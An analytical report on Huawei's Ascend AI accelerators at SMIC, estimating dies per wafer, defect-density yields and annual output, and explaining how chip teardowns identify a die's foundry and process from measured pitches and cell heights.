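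CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* also gives roughly 80 dies per wafer for the 910B. The 910C uses two of the same logic dies. According to Zafar, Morgan Stanley's figure is 78. The exact number depends on the die's proportions, the gaps left for the saw and the unusable rim of the wafer, all of which the formula ignores. An error of two or three dies matters little here because the uncertainty about yield is far larger.

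### Yield from defect density

A die works if no fatal defect lands on it. Suppose defects fall at random across the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die of area A then has A × D fatal defects on average, and the Poisson distribution, which describes how often random independent events occur, gives the chance that it has none:

yield = e^(−A × D)

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so we have to estimate it from an assumed yield. Epoch AI supposes, as an illustration, that Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone processor yields 70%. The natural logarithm of 0.70 is −0.357, and dividing 0.357 by the die area of 1.37 cm² gives 0.26 fatal defects per cm².

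At that density, the 910C's die has an average of 1.73 fatal defects, and only 18% of dies have none. The 950's die has an average of 1.04, and 35% of dies have none.

| | Phone processor | Ascend 950 die | Ascend 910C die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 137 mm² | about 400 mm² | about 665 mm² |
| Whole dies per wafer | 459 | 143 | 80 |
| Average fatal defects per die | 0.36 | 1.04 | 1.73 |
| Yield | 70% | 35% | 18% |
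| Working dies per wafer | 321 | 51 | 14 |
| Share of the wafer's area in working dies | 62% | 29% | 13% |

The phone figure is a little below the 350 processors per wafer in the earlier demand estimate because it allows for dies lost at the wafer's edge. The calculation assumes the same defect density for all three chips. That is doubtful for Huawei's 950, which SMIC probably makes on its newer N+3 process.

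### From working dies to accelerators

The 910C and the 950 each need two logic dies. Manufacturers test dies before assembly, which is necessary at these yields. If Huawei paired untested 910C dies, both would work in only 3% of packages. With testing, the 14 working dies on a wafer make seven pairs. The yield of a multi-die chip is therefore not simply the product of its parts' yields. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for such chips, multiplies wafer, die, packaging and test yields together for single-die chips, but not for multi-die chips, because their manufacturing flow is more complex.

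Some packages fail even when both dies are good. Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived advanced packaging in early 2025, and Epoch AI assumes 80% in its model. Nobody has published a figure for the 950, so the calculation below uses 75% for both chips.

A plant starting 20,000 wafers a month processes 240,000 a year. Each wafer gives 5.3 finished 910Cs (14.2 working dies, divided by two, times 0.75), or about 1.3 million a year. Each wafer gives 19 finished 950s, or about 4.6 million a year. Each total assumes that the plant makes only that accelerator and no other chips, such as phone processors.

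Failed packages also waste memory. A 910C carries eight HBM stacks of 16 GB, so at a 75% packaging yield Huawei uses almost 11 stacks per sellable accelerator, unless it can recover the memory from failed packages. Epoch AI considers HBM a tighter limit on Huawei's output than logic dies. If so, raising packaging yield would increase accelerator output immediately, while raising logic yield might only leave more dies waiting for memory.

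Output is proportional to yield. Halving the yields above would cut annual output to about 640,000 910Cs or 2.3 million 950s, and doubling them would raise it to 2.6 million or 9.1 million. Foundries raise yield by lowering defect density, and the same reduction affects large and small dies very differently. The next table shows the effect for 20,000 wafers a month.

| Fatal defects per cm² | Phone processor yield | 950 die yield | 950s a year | 910C die yield | 910Cs a year |
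|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 50% | 13% | 1.7 million | 3% | 250,000 |
| 0.26 | 70% | 35% | 4.6 million | 18% | 1.3 million |
| 0.10 | 87% | 67% | 8.7 million | 51% | 3.7 million |

The two higher defect densities correspond to the 50% to 70% yields that CSIS reports for SMIC on Huawei's phone processors. The lowest is roughly what TSMC achieved in 2020. CSIS estimates that about 41.5% of Nvidia's first 7nm GPU dies at TSMC were free of defects, which implies 0.10 defects per cm² if the dies were close to the maximum size of about 850 mm².

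At the lowest defect density, Huawei would get less than twice as many phone processors per wafer as at the highest, but about 15 times as many 910Cs. Phone yield is therefore a poor guide to accelerator output. Any phone yield between 50% and 70% would fit what CSIS heard, and across that range the number of 910Cs per wafer varies by a factor of five.

### Clustered defects and dies that partly work

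The Poisson formula tends to underestimate the yield of large dies. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls predictions from this kind of model badly pessimistic for large chips because manufacturing faults tend to cluster. Several defects on the same die spoil only that die.

The usual alternative is the negative binomial model:

yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

The cluster parameter α is small when defects are tightly clustered. According to *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, the clustering effectively disappears once α exceeds 4 or 5, and the result is then close to that of the Poisson model. The negative binomial model is common in recent work on chip costs. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) multiplies the number of dies per wafer by a negative binomial yield and rounds down.

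Setting α = 2 gives fairly strong clustering. If the defect density is again chosen so that the phone processor yields 70%, the 950's die yields 41% instead of 35%, and the 910C's yields 26% instead of 18%. Annual output from 20,000 wafers a month rises to 5.2 million 950s or 1.9 million 910Cs. The correction is proportionally much bigger for the larger die, so a forecaster who uses the Poisson formula will overstate how much worse SMIC does on the 910C than on the 950.

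CSIS's yield figures allow a comparison of the two models, though they are too rough to settle which is better. CSIS reports a 20% yield for the 910B die and 50% to 70% for phone processors. Under the Poisson formula, a 20% yield on the large die implies 72% on a 137 mm² processor, just above the reported range. The negative binomial formula with α = 2 implies 64%, which is within the range.

Both formulas also assume that a defect anywhere on the die is fatal, though defects in some places do no harm. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, therefore uses only the "critical area", the part of the die where a defect causes a fault. A defect density derived from a phone processor's yield already allows for harmless defects, but only if accelerators have the same proportion of critical area as phone chips, which outsiders can't check.

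A larger complication is that an accelerator with a fatal defect may still be saleable, because its logic die consists largely of identical cores and a designer can include spare ones or switch off those that fail. Nvidia disables damaged parts by blowing tiny fuses, according to CSIS. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) calculates an "effective yield" that allows for spare cores, separately from the baseline yield.

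At the defect density used above, 31% of 910C dies have exactly one fatal defect. If half of the die's area consists of cores that Huawei can disable, half of those dies are recoverable, and the saleable share rises from 18% to 33% without any improvement in SMIC's process.

It isn't clear how often Huawei sells Ascend chips with defective cores disabled. *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* (Tom's Hardware) says that most Ascend parts ship with some compute elements disabled, but CSIS says that customers have little demand for Huawei's degraded chips. Both could be right if Huawei sets the official specification low enough that a chip with a few dead cores still meets it.

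### Reported yields

Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes yields, so the available figures come from anonymous sources and bank analysts. In 2024, TrendForce relayed a report that yields were about 20% for the 910C and 50% for the 910B. Commercial production generally requires 70%. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40%. Tsai and Li write in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that this made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60%.

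Within weeks, CSIS disputed the Financial Times figure and put the yield at 20%. The investment bank Mizuho then estimated around 30% for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Zafar reports that Morgan Stanley expected 30% for the 910B by the end of 2025 and 70% by 2027, although he relied on a snippet of the bank's report on social media.

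The next table gives the defect density that each die yield implies under the Poisson formula, and the number of 910Cs that 20,000 wafers a month would produce at that yield if 75% survived packaging.

| Source | Date | Chip | Yield | Implied defects per cm² | 910Cs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | 2024 | 910C | about 20% | 0.24 | 1.4 million |
| TrendForce | 2024 | 910B | about 50% | 0.10 | 3.6 million |
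| Tsai and Li, from the Financial Times | February 2025 | 910C | nearly 40% | 0.14 | 2.9 million |
| CSIS | March 2025 | 910B | about 20% | 0.24 | 1.4 million |
| TechNode, from Mizuho | May 2025 | 910C | about 30% | 0.18 | 2.2 million |
| Zafar, from Morgan Stanley | Forecast for end of 2025 | 910B | 30% | 0.18 | 2.2 million |
| Zafar, from Morgan Stanley | Forecast for 2027 | 910B | 70% | 0.05 | 5.1 million |

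The 2024 figures of 50% for the 910B and 20% for the 910C can't both be die yields, because the two chips use essentially the same logic die. The 50% could be the yield of a single die, and the 20% the yield of the whole two-die package. If half of the dies work, the chance that two untested dies both work is 25%, and a 75% packaging survival rate lowers that to 19%. In that case, using the 20% as a die yield and then deducting packaging losses would count the same failures twice.

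Differing definitions could also explain the dispute between CSIS and the Financial Times. CSIS counts only dies with no defect that affects performance, and suggests that the newspaper's sources may have included degraded ones. Counting dies with a single defect raises the calculated yield from 18% to 33% under modest assumptions, which supports this explanation. If CSIS is right, both figures could describe the same production line, and the one to use in a forecast depends on which dies Huawei is willing to sell.

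Morgan Stanley's 70% yield figure for 2027 is hard to believe if it counts only defect-free dies. That would require a foundry short of inspection and measurement equipment to reach about half the defect density TSMC had in 2020. The figure is more plausible if it includes dies with disabled cores.

All these estimates attribute the chips to SMIC, but TechInsights later found TSMC dies in the 910C samples it opened. The sources of the estimates probably didn't know this. An informant who saw how many accelerators came out of Huawei's packaging lines could have been seeing TSMC's yield, SMIC's or a mixture. The 50% yield reported for the 910B in 2024 is almost exactly what a 665 mm² die would yield at TSMC's 2020 defect density. This could easily be a coincidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating the highest figures as evidence of the yields SMIC can achieve.

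A range of 20% to 30% seems most reasonable for SMIC's defect-free yield on a die this size in 2025, based on CSIS's sources, Mizuho and Morgan Stanley. The phone yields suggest the bottom of that range or lower. A 70% phone yield implies 18% for this die under the Poisson formula and 26% with α = 2, while a 50% phone yield implies 3% and 11%. Epoch AI's 70% yield for the phone processor, published in 2026, is an assumption, so it doesn't show whether SMIC has improved since.

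### Testing "millions of dies a month"

These formulas are enough to check a widely repeated claim. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month "to produce millions of Ascend die per month", referring to the 910B and 910C. At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million dies, so SMIC could not make two million a month from them even if every die worked. At an 18% yield it would make about 285,000 a month, and at 40% about 640,000.

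The claim is still doubtful even with smaller dies. The same wafers would hold 2.9 million Ascend 950 dies, so producing two million working dies would require a 70% yield, about twice what Epoch AI's assumption implies.

Patel and colleagues almost certainly meant millions a year. In the same article, they say that SMIC's entire advanced capacity, which they put at 45,000 wafers a month, could make tens of millions of dies a year. If 20,000 wafers a month made millions of dies each month, 45,000 would make at least 54 million a year, more than the wafers could physically hold. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* also reports the claim as several million chips a year.

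At an 18% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would supply 3.4 million 910C dies a year. 3DTested also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of up to 1.2 million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2025, or 400,000 a month. Making that many from 20,000 wafers a month would require 20 working dies per wafer, a yield of 25%.

A monthly figure in the millions can come from counting every die on the wafer, including defective ones. The CSIS example behind Wccftech's 400,000 910Cs a month starts from 4 million dies counted this way. At a 20% yield, only 800,000 of them would be fully functional, and packaging losses would cut the number of accelerators to 300,000.

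### Why Huawei moved to smaller dies

The 950 has about 800 mm² of logic silicon in two dies. Huawei could in principle have used a single die of that size, which would be just under the maximum die size. A wafer would hold about 65 such dies, and at 0.26 defects per cm², 12% would work, giving eight accelerators before packaging. Splitting the same silicon into two dies gives 25 accelerators, because a defect ruins only 400 mm² instead of 800 mm².

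The 950 also has less silicon than the 910C, and so less computing power. Epoch AI converts each chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing peak speeds. A 910C, with 800 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format, counts as about 0.8 of an H100, and a 950 counts as about 0.5. Huawei therefore gets only 2.2 times as much computing power from a wafer of 950s as from a wafer of 910Cs, even though it gets 3.6 times as many chips.

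Even that gain depends on N+3's defect density, which is probably higher than N+2's because N+3 has extra processing steps. If the density were double the assumed figure, only 12% of the 950's dies would work, and 20,000 wafers a month would make 1.6 million accelerators a year instead of 4.6 million. At about 2.2 times the assumed figure, Huawei would get no more 950s from a wafer than 910Cs from an N+2 wafer, and less computing power per wafer than before.

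Splitting the logic across two dies means they have to exchange data through the package, which is slower and uses more power than wiring on a single die. Each additional part also adds a chance that assembly fails. Nvidia's Blackwell, which TSMC makes, has the same drawbacks because it also combines two dies, but each of them is as large as lithography machines allow. Dies that large are practical at TSMC's defect densities but would be very wasteful at SMIC's.

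### Why phone chips are easier

The same SMIC production line can therefore look successful when it makes phone processors and unsuccessful when it makes accelerators. At a 70% phone yield, one wafer supplies processors for about 320 phones. The same wafer would supply 910C dies for about five accelerators, which is why Ascend dies received a low share of capacity in 2025.

Wafer costs alone don't explain why the Ascend line would have become profitable only at a 40% yield. At the $10,000 a wafer assumed earlier, a working phone processor costs about $31 and a working 910C die about $700. Two dies, plus the share lost in failed packages, come to roughly $1,900 per accelerator. Epoch AI thinks $20,000 is a reasonable guess at the price of a 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, and the 910C's price is probably of the same order. Huawei could absorb $1,900 of silicon at that price.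 The scarcity of wafers matters more, because a wafer used for five accelerators can't supply 320 phones.

Phone processors also suit Huawei's new technique of bonding two logic dies face to face. Epoch AI calculates that if phone dies have a 70% yield, about half of the stacks made from two of them would work, compared with about 1% of stacks made from two 800 mm² dies, before counting bonding failures. Huawei used the technique first in its phones and doesn't plan to use it in an Ascend chip until 2030.

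Making phone chips in volume should eventually improve accelerator yields. CSIS notes that engineers improve yield by experimenting, so they learn faster on a line that processes more wafers, and fixing the cause of a defect in phone processors also helps accelerators made on the same process. SMIC's shortage of inspection and measurement tools slowed this progress, according to CSIS, because engineers can't fix defects they can't find. CSIS reported that SMIC had obtained more of this equipment from other Chinese plants by early 2025 and expected its yield to rise well above 20% as a result, though not to match TSMC's best.

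## Identifying the foundry and process from the die itself

Capacity and yield estimates for SMIC only help to forecast Huawei's output if SMIC makes Huawei's dies. Checking this requires a teardown of a finished chip. The early stages are quick and leave the chip intact, but they give only hints about the foundry. The later stages destroy the die and produce images of structures a few nanometres wide, along with measurements that can identify the process.

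### Buying the device and examining the package

Teardown firms buy their samples on the open market. That is how TechInsights got the first SMIC 7nm chip it identified, a Bitcoin-mining chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. Firms usually need more than one sample. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and concluded that perfect results take several samples of the same chip, partly because mistakes in preparing a sample can't be undone. Products that look alike can also differ inside. Ahmad and Wagner bought 16 GB versions of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone and found memory from Samsung in some and from the Chinese maker CXMT in others.

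The package usually carries a part number. Huawei's 2023 phone processor, the Kirin 9000S, has the code Hi36A0 GFCV120, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*. The later Kirin 9020 has Hi36C0 and GFCV110, according to Wccftech. These codes identify the Huawei design but not the foundry.

A date on the package can help identify the foundry, because the die must have been made by then. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* gives week 35 of 2020, the end of August, as the packaging date of a laptop processor called the Kirin 9006C. That was just before TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei, so TSMC could have made the die lawfully. A 2025 packaging date would not have shown whether the die was made before or after the cutoff.

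Markings can also be wrong, since relabelling is a known form of counterfeiting. Talukder, Menon and colleagues (2019), in *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory*, found a probable case while testing memory modules. Two modules had the same layout version on their labels, but one module's circuit board matched a different version, so the researchers concluded that that module was either a fake or mislabelled.

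X-rays show what is inside an unopened package, including the number of dies and how they are stacked. Ahmad and Wagner used X-ray computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many views, to estimate the area of the CXMT memory dies. Dividing the known capacity by this area gave a density of about 0.3 gigabits per mm², which fits CXMT's G4 process. This method doesn't work for logic dies, because their designers rarely publish transistor counts and laboratory X-ray scanners can't resolve the transistors.

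### Opening the package and photographing the die

Most packages are plastic, and labs usually dissolve them with acid. According to Karadağ and colleagues, labs mill off the metal lid when it covers several dies, as in some advanced packages. Exposing the Kirin 9030's processor takes several steps because it lies under a thin organic sheet of wiring, with a separate memory package on top of that.

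A photograph of the bare die shows its size, its main blocks and any marks on its surface. The marks on a memory die can identify its manufacturer, because memory companies manufacture the dies they design. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung's mark on the memory in a Kirin 9030 Pro and identified the exact part and the Samsung process used to make it. The foundry that made a logic die is harder to identify, because the marks may come from the designer and not the foundry.

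A logic die can carry traces of the foundry that made it. In 2023, TechInsights concluded from "various identifying features on the die" that SMIC had manufactured the Kirin 9000S. It didn't name those features in its announcement, so outsiders can't check the inference.

Die size is a poor clue to the foundry or process. The Kirin 9000S measured 107 mm², close to the 105 mm² of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on a much denser 5nm process. Huawei had fitted its design to about the same area.

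Comparing the same block in two chips gives better evidence of a process change than comparing their total areas. The Kirin 9030 has almost the same total area as the Kirin 9020, but Ahmad and Wagner found that each of its middle-sized processor cores was about 22% smaller, with almost no change in design. A 128 KiB cache block had shrunk by 18%, from 0.0477 to 0.0392 mm². Shrinkage on that scale is good evidence of a denser process, although some of it may come from a more compact layout, and it doesn't identify the foundry.

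### Stripping layers and cutting cross-sections

A 7nm-class die has more than ten layers of wiring above a single layer of transistors. To see them from above, a lab removes one layer at a time with liquid chemicals, polishing or ion beams. It has to keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth, or it will damage the next layer. The lab then photographs each exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope in small overlapping tiles, which software joins into one image.

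Imaging a chip layer by layer can recover its whole circuit, but errors are common because dust hides wires, leftover material blurs the image, and closely spaced lines run together. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker et al., 2026) describes software trained to find the metal lines in such images. Its lowest error rate was 0.72% on chips it had seen in training and 5.53% on unfamiliar ones. These errors matter when copying or checking a circuit, where one missing wire changes the logic, but much less when identifying a foundry, which depends on the spacing of lines that repeat across the whole chip.

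Cross-sections are the main source of evidence about the process. The lab cuts vertically through all the layers, thins the slice and images it in a transmission electron microscope. The lab needs two cuts at right angles. A "fin-cut" shows the transistor fins and the even-numbered wiring layers, and a "gate-cut" shows the gates and the odd-numbered wiring layers. Labs often cross-section one die before stripping the layers off another, because the cross-section shows how thick each layer is.

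The images cover a tiny part of the die, and a cut can easily land in the wrong place. Ahmad and Wagner's pictures of standard cells are 562.5 nm wide, about one twenty-thousandth of the width of the Kirin 9030. They aimed one cut at the logic in the graphics processor and found a strange pattern of rows, with three fins of one type and five of the other, that looked like an unusual logic cell. They then mapped the chemical elements by energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, which reads the X-rays each element gives off under an electron beam, and found that they had cut into the memory next door. The memory cell was 406 nm high, while the chip's logic cells are 228 nm high. Their description of the process would have been badly wrong if they had mistaken the memory cell for a logic cell.

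Even a good cross-section doesn't show which machines made the chip, as TechInsights said in 2022 in answers to common questions, which tonyget reposted in the SemiWiki thread *New report from techinsight*. It does show shapes, materials and dimensions. Ahmad and Wagner could tell from line widths whether SMIC and TSMC had used double or quadruple patterning, but didn't try to identify which layers TSMC had printed with EUV light. The teardown is therefore consistent with SMIC having worked without EUV, but that conclusion rests mainly on the export ban.

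Some labs then measure the transistors electrically. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* covers individual transistors in one of that chip's processor cores. Such tests help judge how good a process is, but the dimensions are usually more useful for identifying it.

### Why the dimensions point to a foundry

A foundry's rules for each process limit how closely the smallest features can be packed. Chip designers choose which circuits to build and where to put them within these limits, so the same minimum spacings recur throughout every chip made on the process, whoever designed it.

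Modern logic chips use FinFETs, transistors in which current flows through thin upright walls of silicon called fins. A gate crosses the fins and switches the current on and off. Pitch is the distance from the centre of one feature to the centre of the next. Fin pitch is measured between neighbouring fins, and contacted gate pitch, or gate pitch, between neighbouring gates with room for an electrical contact between them. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that sit in rows, and the cell height is the height of one row. The wiring layers above are numbered upwards from M0, and the metal pitch of a layer is measured between its neighbouring wires.

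Foundries use different pitches because each pitch is a compromise. *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022) breaks the gate pitch down into the length of the gate, the width of the contact and the thickness of the insulation between them. Leakage limits how short the gate can be, resistance how narrow the contact can be, and capacitance how thin the insulation can be. A foundry that struggles with any of these limits has to use a larger pitch.

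A foundry also has a reason to keep a process's dimensions fixed once customers have designed chips around them. Customers moving from TSMC's N7 to N7+, a version of its 7nm process that used EUV for four layers, had to redo their physical layouts, according to WikiChip. A process therefore tends to keep the same dimensions for years, so an old sample is useful as a reference for a new chip.

Wire widths can also indicate how a layer was patterned. The four wires that quadruple patterning makes from each printed line tend to differ slightly in width. The M0 wires in the Kirin 9030 alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm, which fits quadruple patterning. Its M1 and M2 wires fit double patterning.

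Reconstructing the patterning sequence can take several cuts through the die. In the Kirin 9030's processor cores, the fins come in pairs about 32 nm apart, separated by alternating gaps of 78 and 88 nm. Ahmad and Wagner settled on printed lines spaced uniformly at 128 nm because that also explained the more complicated fin pattern in the chip's memory. Lines spaced alternately at 120 and 110 nm could also have produced the pattern in the cores, though few would expect such an awkward scheme. The measurements are consistent with each other. One cell spans two pairs and two gaps, which add up to 230 nm (32 + 78 + 32 + 88), close to the measured cell height of 228 nm.

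### The Kirin 9030 compared with TSMC's processes

For comparison, Ahmad and Wagner used the Helio G99, a budget phone processor that MediaTek designed and TSMC made on N6. The table gives their results in nanometres, except in the last row. They state the cell height for SMIC's older N+2 process. The other N+2 values, and the N6 values for M1 and M3, are calculated from the percentage changes they report. The N7 column mostly gives WikiChip's design rules for TSMC's first 7nm process. All the gate pitches and cell heights are for a foundry's densest cells.

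| Measure | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N7 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | – | 30–32 | 30 | 34 |
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 | 240 |
| M0 pitch | 40 | 32.5 | 40 | about 40 |
| M1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 40 (see below) | 57 |
| M2 pitch | 42 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| M3 pitch | 44 | 44 | 40 | 40 |
| M1 wires for every two gates | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| M0 patterning | – | quadruple | double | double |
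| Densest memory cell (µm²) | about 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.027 | – |

Several of these measures would not distinguish N+3 from N6. Both have a 57 nm gate pitch and a 40 nm M2 pitch. Their fin pitches differ by only 2 to 4 nm, and the published figures for TSMC disagree by about as much. WikiChip gives 30 nm for N7, while Ahmad and Wagner say 33 nm is the usual figure and measured 34 nm on N6, which is supposed to have kept N7's pitches.

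Other measures distinguish SMIC's N+3 from TSMC's N6. N+3's cells are 5% shorter, its M3 pitch is 10% larger and its M0 pitch is 19% smaller. The biggest difference is in M1, where SMIC fits three wires for every two gates and TSMC fits two. An analyst can see this by counting, without measuring anything. A gate-cut image 562.5 nm wide would show about ten gates in either chip, but about 15 M1 wires in SMIC's and ten in TSMC's.

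Published design rules for M1 can also mislead. WikiChip lists a 40 nm M1 pitch for N7, close to SMIC's 42 nm on N+2, but 40 nm seems to be the minimum the rules allow, and chips can use a wider pitch. Ahmad and Wagner say that TSMC has used three M1 wires for every two gates only on N7+, the 5nm family and an early 3nm process. By that account, an N7 chip would have an M1 pitch of 57 nm, like the N6 chip they cut open. Comparing a suspect chip with another chip is therefore safer than comparing it with published rules.

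The exception for N7+ matters for Huawei because its original Ascend 910 accelerator used that process, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*. If Ahmad and Wagner are right, that die would have SMIC's three-to-two ratio even though TSMC made it. Density wouldn't clearly distinguish the two foundries either. WikiChip puts N7+ at about 1.2 times N7's 91.2 million transistors per mm², or about 109 million, and N+3 has 113.4 million. An analyst who relied on the ratio and density could easily attribute an old TSMC die to SMIC, and would need the individual pitches or a date to tell them apart.

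Gate pitch alone can also mislead an analyst. On TSMC's N7, the denser cells have a gate pitch of 57 nm and the high-performance cells have 64 nm, according to WikiChip. SMIC's N+2 has a gate pitch of 63 nm, close to that of TSMC's high-performance cells. But those TSMC cells are 300 nm high and SMIC's are 252 nm, so an analyst who measures both pitch and cell height can tell them apart.

The microscope's scale can also be slightly off. N+3's gate pitch, cell height and M1 pitch are all 9.5% smaller than N+2's, so a scale error of that size would make an N+2 chip look like N+3 on all three. The M0 pitch still wouldn't match, because it would measure 36 nm and N+3's is 32.5 nm. An error this large is unlikely in a competent lab, which can check the scale against the regular spacing of atoms in silicon. But it shows why analysts prefer a set of measurements whose proportions differ between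 processes.

Local irregularities add smaller errors. Ahmad and Wagner measured about 43 nm for M2 on N6, where 40 nm is standard, and blamed sparse wiring at that spot. That 7.5% error is larger than the 5% difference in cell height between N+3 and N6. Cell height is more dependable because rows of cells repeat across a block, while wires run only where the design needs them. They also warn that they measured fin shape, which was taller and narrower on N+3 than on N6, from only a handful of cuts.

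The dimensions and the density figures are consistent. Cell height times gate pitch is 12,996 nm² for N+3 and 13,680 nm² for N6, and the ratio of these areas accounts for the whole difference in density between the two processes. The area for N+3 is 18% smaller than for N+2, in line with the shrinkage of the cache blocks in the die photographs. If N+2's cells were otherwise similar, it would have about 93 million transistors per mm². That is nearly the same as TSMC's N7, so density can place a chip in the 7nm class but is a poor way to identify its manufacturer.

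TechInsights identified the process six months before Ahmad and Wagner published, when observers still disagreed about whether it was a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' public summary gives no measurements, but Ahmad and Wagner's figures support its conclusion that N+3 falls well short of 5nm. They estimate that N+3 is about 18% less dense than TSMC's 5nm process, and that SMIC would have to reduce the cell height to 198 nm and the gate pitch to 54 nm to match it.

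Neither firm could compare the Kirin 9030 with an earlier N+3 chip, because none was known, so they looked for similarities to SMIC's N+2 process. Both processes have three M1 wires for every two gates, an M3 pitch of 44 nm and a cell exactly four gate pitches high. Their two thickest wiring layers also have the same pitches, 1,920 and 4,600 nm. A foundry developing a new process would normally keep whatever still worked, so these shared features together point strongly to SMIC.

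TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* has since reconstructed the sequence of steps used to make the chip, including the complete set of lithography masks. The two firms now disagree mainly about how impressive N+3 is. Ahmad and Wagner's headline said that its M0 pitch is tighter than that of Intel's 18A, a far more advanced process, though they also called the comparison cherry-picked. They explain that Intel can space its wires further apart because it has moved the power supply to the back of the chip. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* ridiculed such comparisons and estimated that SMIC had fallen from four years behind in 2023 to six. A tight M0 pitch helps identify the foundry because it is unusual, whether or not it is an achievement.

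### How analysts identified the first SMIC 7nm chips

The first evidence that SMIC could make 7nm-class chips was a Bitcoin-mining chip from MinerVa. It measured only 19.3 mm², and MinerVa said production had started in July 2021. A year later, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology" for it.

Jones judged SMIC's process to be 7nm-class, although its pitches alone would make it a 10nm process. According to Jones, the fin pitch was larger than on TSMC's 10nm process, and the gate and M2 pitches were the same. But SMIC's cells were only six M2 wires high, compared with 8.25 for TSMC's. WikiChip's figures imply an M2 pitch of about 42 nm for TSMC's 10nm process, which would make SMIC's cells about 252 nm high and TSMC's about 346 nm. SMIC also saved space at the boundaries between cells with a technique called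 a single diffusion break. Jones calculated a density of 89 million transistors per mm², close to that of Samsung's and TSMC's first 7nm processes.

TechInsights reached the same view for much the same reason. Clarke reports in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that it classed the process as 7nm by cell height and width, while acknowledging that the fin, gate and metal pitches were relaxed. Clarke objected that the public documents omitted the M1 pitch, one of the main parameters of a process.

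A mining chip is also an easy test for a foundry. This one was small, and TechInsights considered mining less sensitive than most applications to variations in the process. The chip did not show whether SMIC could make a full processor, which needs dense memory cells alongside its logic.

A teardown measures a die's dimensions but can't show the name of its process, which comes from the foundry, its customers or convention. SemiAnalysis called the miner's process N+2 in July 2022, while TechInsights called it N+1, the name SemiAnalysis now uses.

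In September 2023, TechInsights analysed the Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, and attributed the die to SMIC. The first lab results showed features finer than those of SMIC's 14nm process but coarser than those of any 5nm process the firm had seen. Measurements of the gate pitch, fin pitch and lower metal pitches then put the chip in the 7nm class. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes the process as the most advanced one without EUV, and capable of supporting a complete system on a chip with built-in memory, that the firm had found in a commercial chip from a Chinese foundry.

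Later Kirin processors were easier to identify because analysts had the 9000S as a reference. TechInsights assigned the Kirin 9020 to N+2 because its smallest features, critical dimensions and wiring layers matched the 9000S's, according to Wccftech.

TechInsights attributed the Kirin 9006C, a laptop processor that some observers took for a Chinese 5nm chip, to TSMC with "high confidence". It dismantled the laptop for Bloomberg News, SCMP reported, and found a 2020 date, a package similar to the Kirin 9000's, and the same process and wiring layers as that chip, which TSMC had made.

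Matching wiring layers are strong evidence in such cases, but a mismatch would have been weak evidence. The lowest layers depend mostly on the process, while designers have much more freedom higher up. The Kirin 9030's wires are no more than 148 nm apart up to the M11 layer, while the Helio G99's are already 850 nm apart by M9. Ahmad and Wagner note that two phone processors on the same process can have very different wiring. If two chips match all the way up, the same company probably designed them for the same process.

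### Could SMIC's process pass for TSMC's?

When TechInsights first described the miner chip, it wrote that the images suggested "a close copy" of TSMC's 7nm process. This was credible because TSMC had already sued SMIC twice for copying its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*, and because SMIC had hired TSMC staff. Wccftech's *China’s Largest Chipmaker Copied TSMC’s Chip Designs Say Reports* cites a Taiwanese newspaper that called the two companies' 7nm chips virtually the same. TechInsights' follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, reported "many similarities".

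This resemblance led heise online to doubt whether a teardown could distinguish the two foundries' dies. But even if SMIC had copied TSMC's materials, transistor shape and order of process steps, analysts could still tell the chips apart if their dimensions differed.

SMIC's 7nm process differed from TSMC's from the start. Jones accepted that SMIC might have adopted elements of TSMC's process, but noted that all the miner chip's pitches were relaxed to 10nm dimensions or larger. But the chip also had a single diffusion break, a more advanced feature that TSMC's first 7nm process lacked. Jones took the large gate pitch as a sign that SMIC was still struggling with its contacts and insulation, which copying TSMC's design wouldn't have fixed.

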